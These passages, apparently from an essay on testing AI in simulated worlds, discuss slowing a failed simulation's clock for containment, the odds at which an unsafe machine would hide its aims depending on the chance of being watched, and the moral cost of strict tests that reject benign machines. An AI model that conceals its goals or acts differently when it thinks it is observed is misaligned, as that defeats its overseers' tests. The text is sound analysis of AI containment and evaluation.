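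Chalmers would slow the clock of a simulated world that fails instead of switching it off. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings would slow down together. At a millionth of normal speed, a year outside would be about half a minute inside. The simulation would need far less computing power but just as much storage. Slowing the clock also helps with containment, because it reverses the position of Vinge's prisoner, who thinks faster than his guards. The guards would have a year to respond to whatever the inhabitants thought of in half a minute.

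Preserving failed machines might also make the tests more reliable, because an unsafe machine has less reason to hide its aims if it loses less by being caught. A machine that stood to lose a hundred times what it could gain by misbehaving would hold back if it thought the chance of being watched was above about 1%. If it stood to lose only four times what it could gain, it would hold back only if it thought the chance was above 20%. This works only if the machine knows and believes that failed machines are preserved, and builders who want to hide their existence from it can hardly tell it so.

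A strict test makes the moral problem harder because it rejects benign machines as well as dangerous ones. If the 99% test also failed half of the benign machines, the builders would set aside, on average, nearly one benign machine for every machine they released. They couldn't tell which one it was, so they would have to guard it as closely as the others and keep its computer running for as long as they thought its inhabitants might be conscious.
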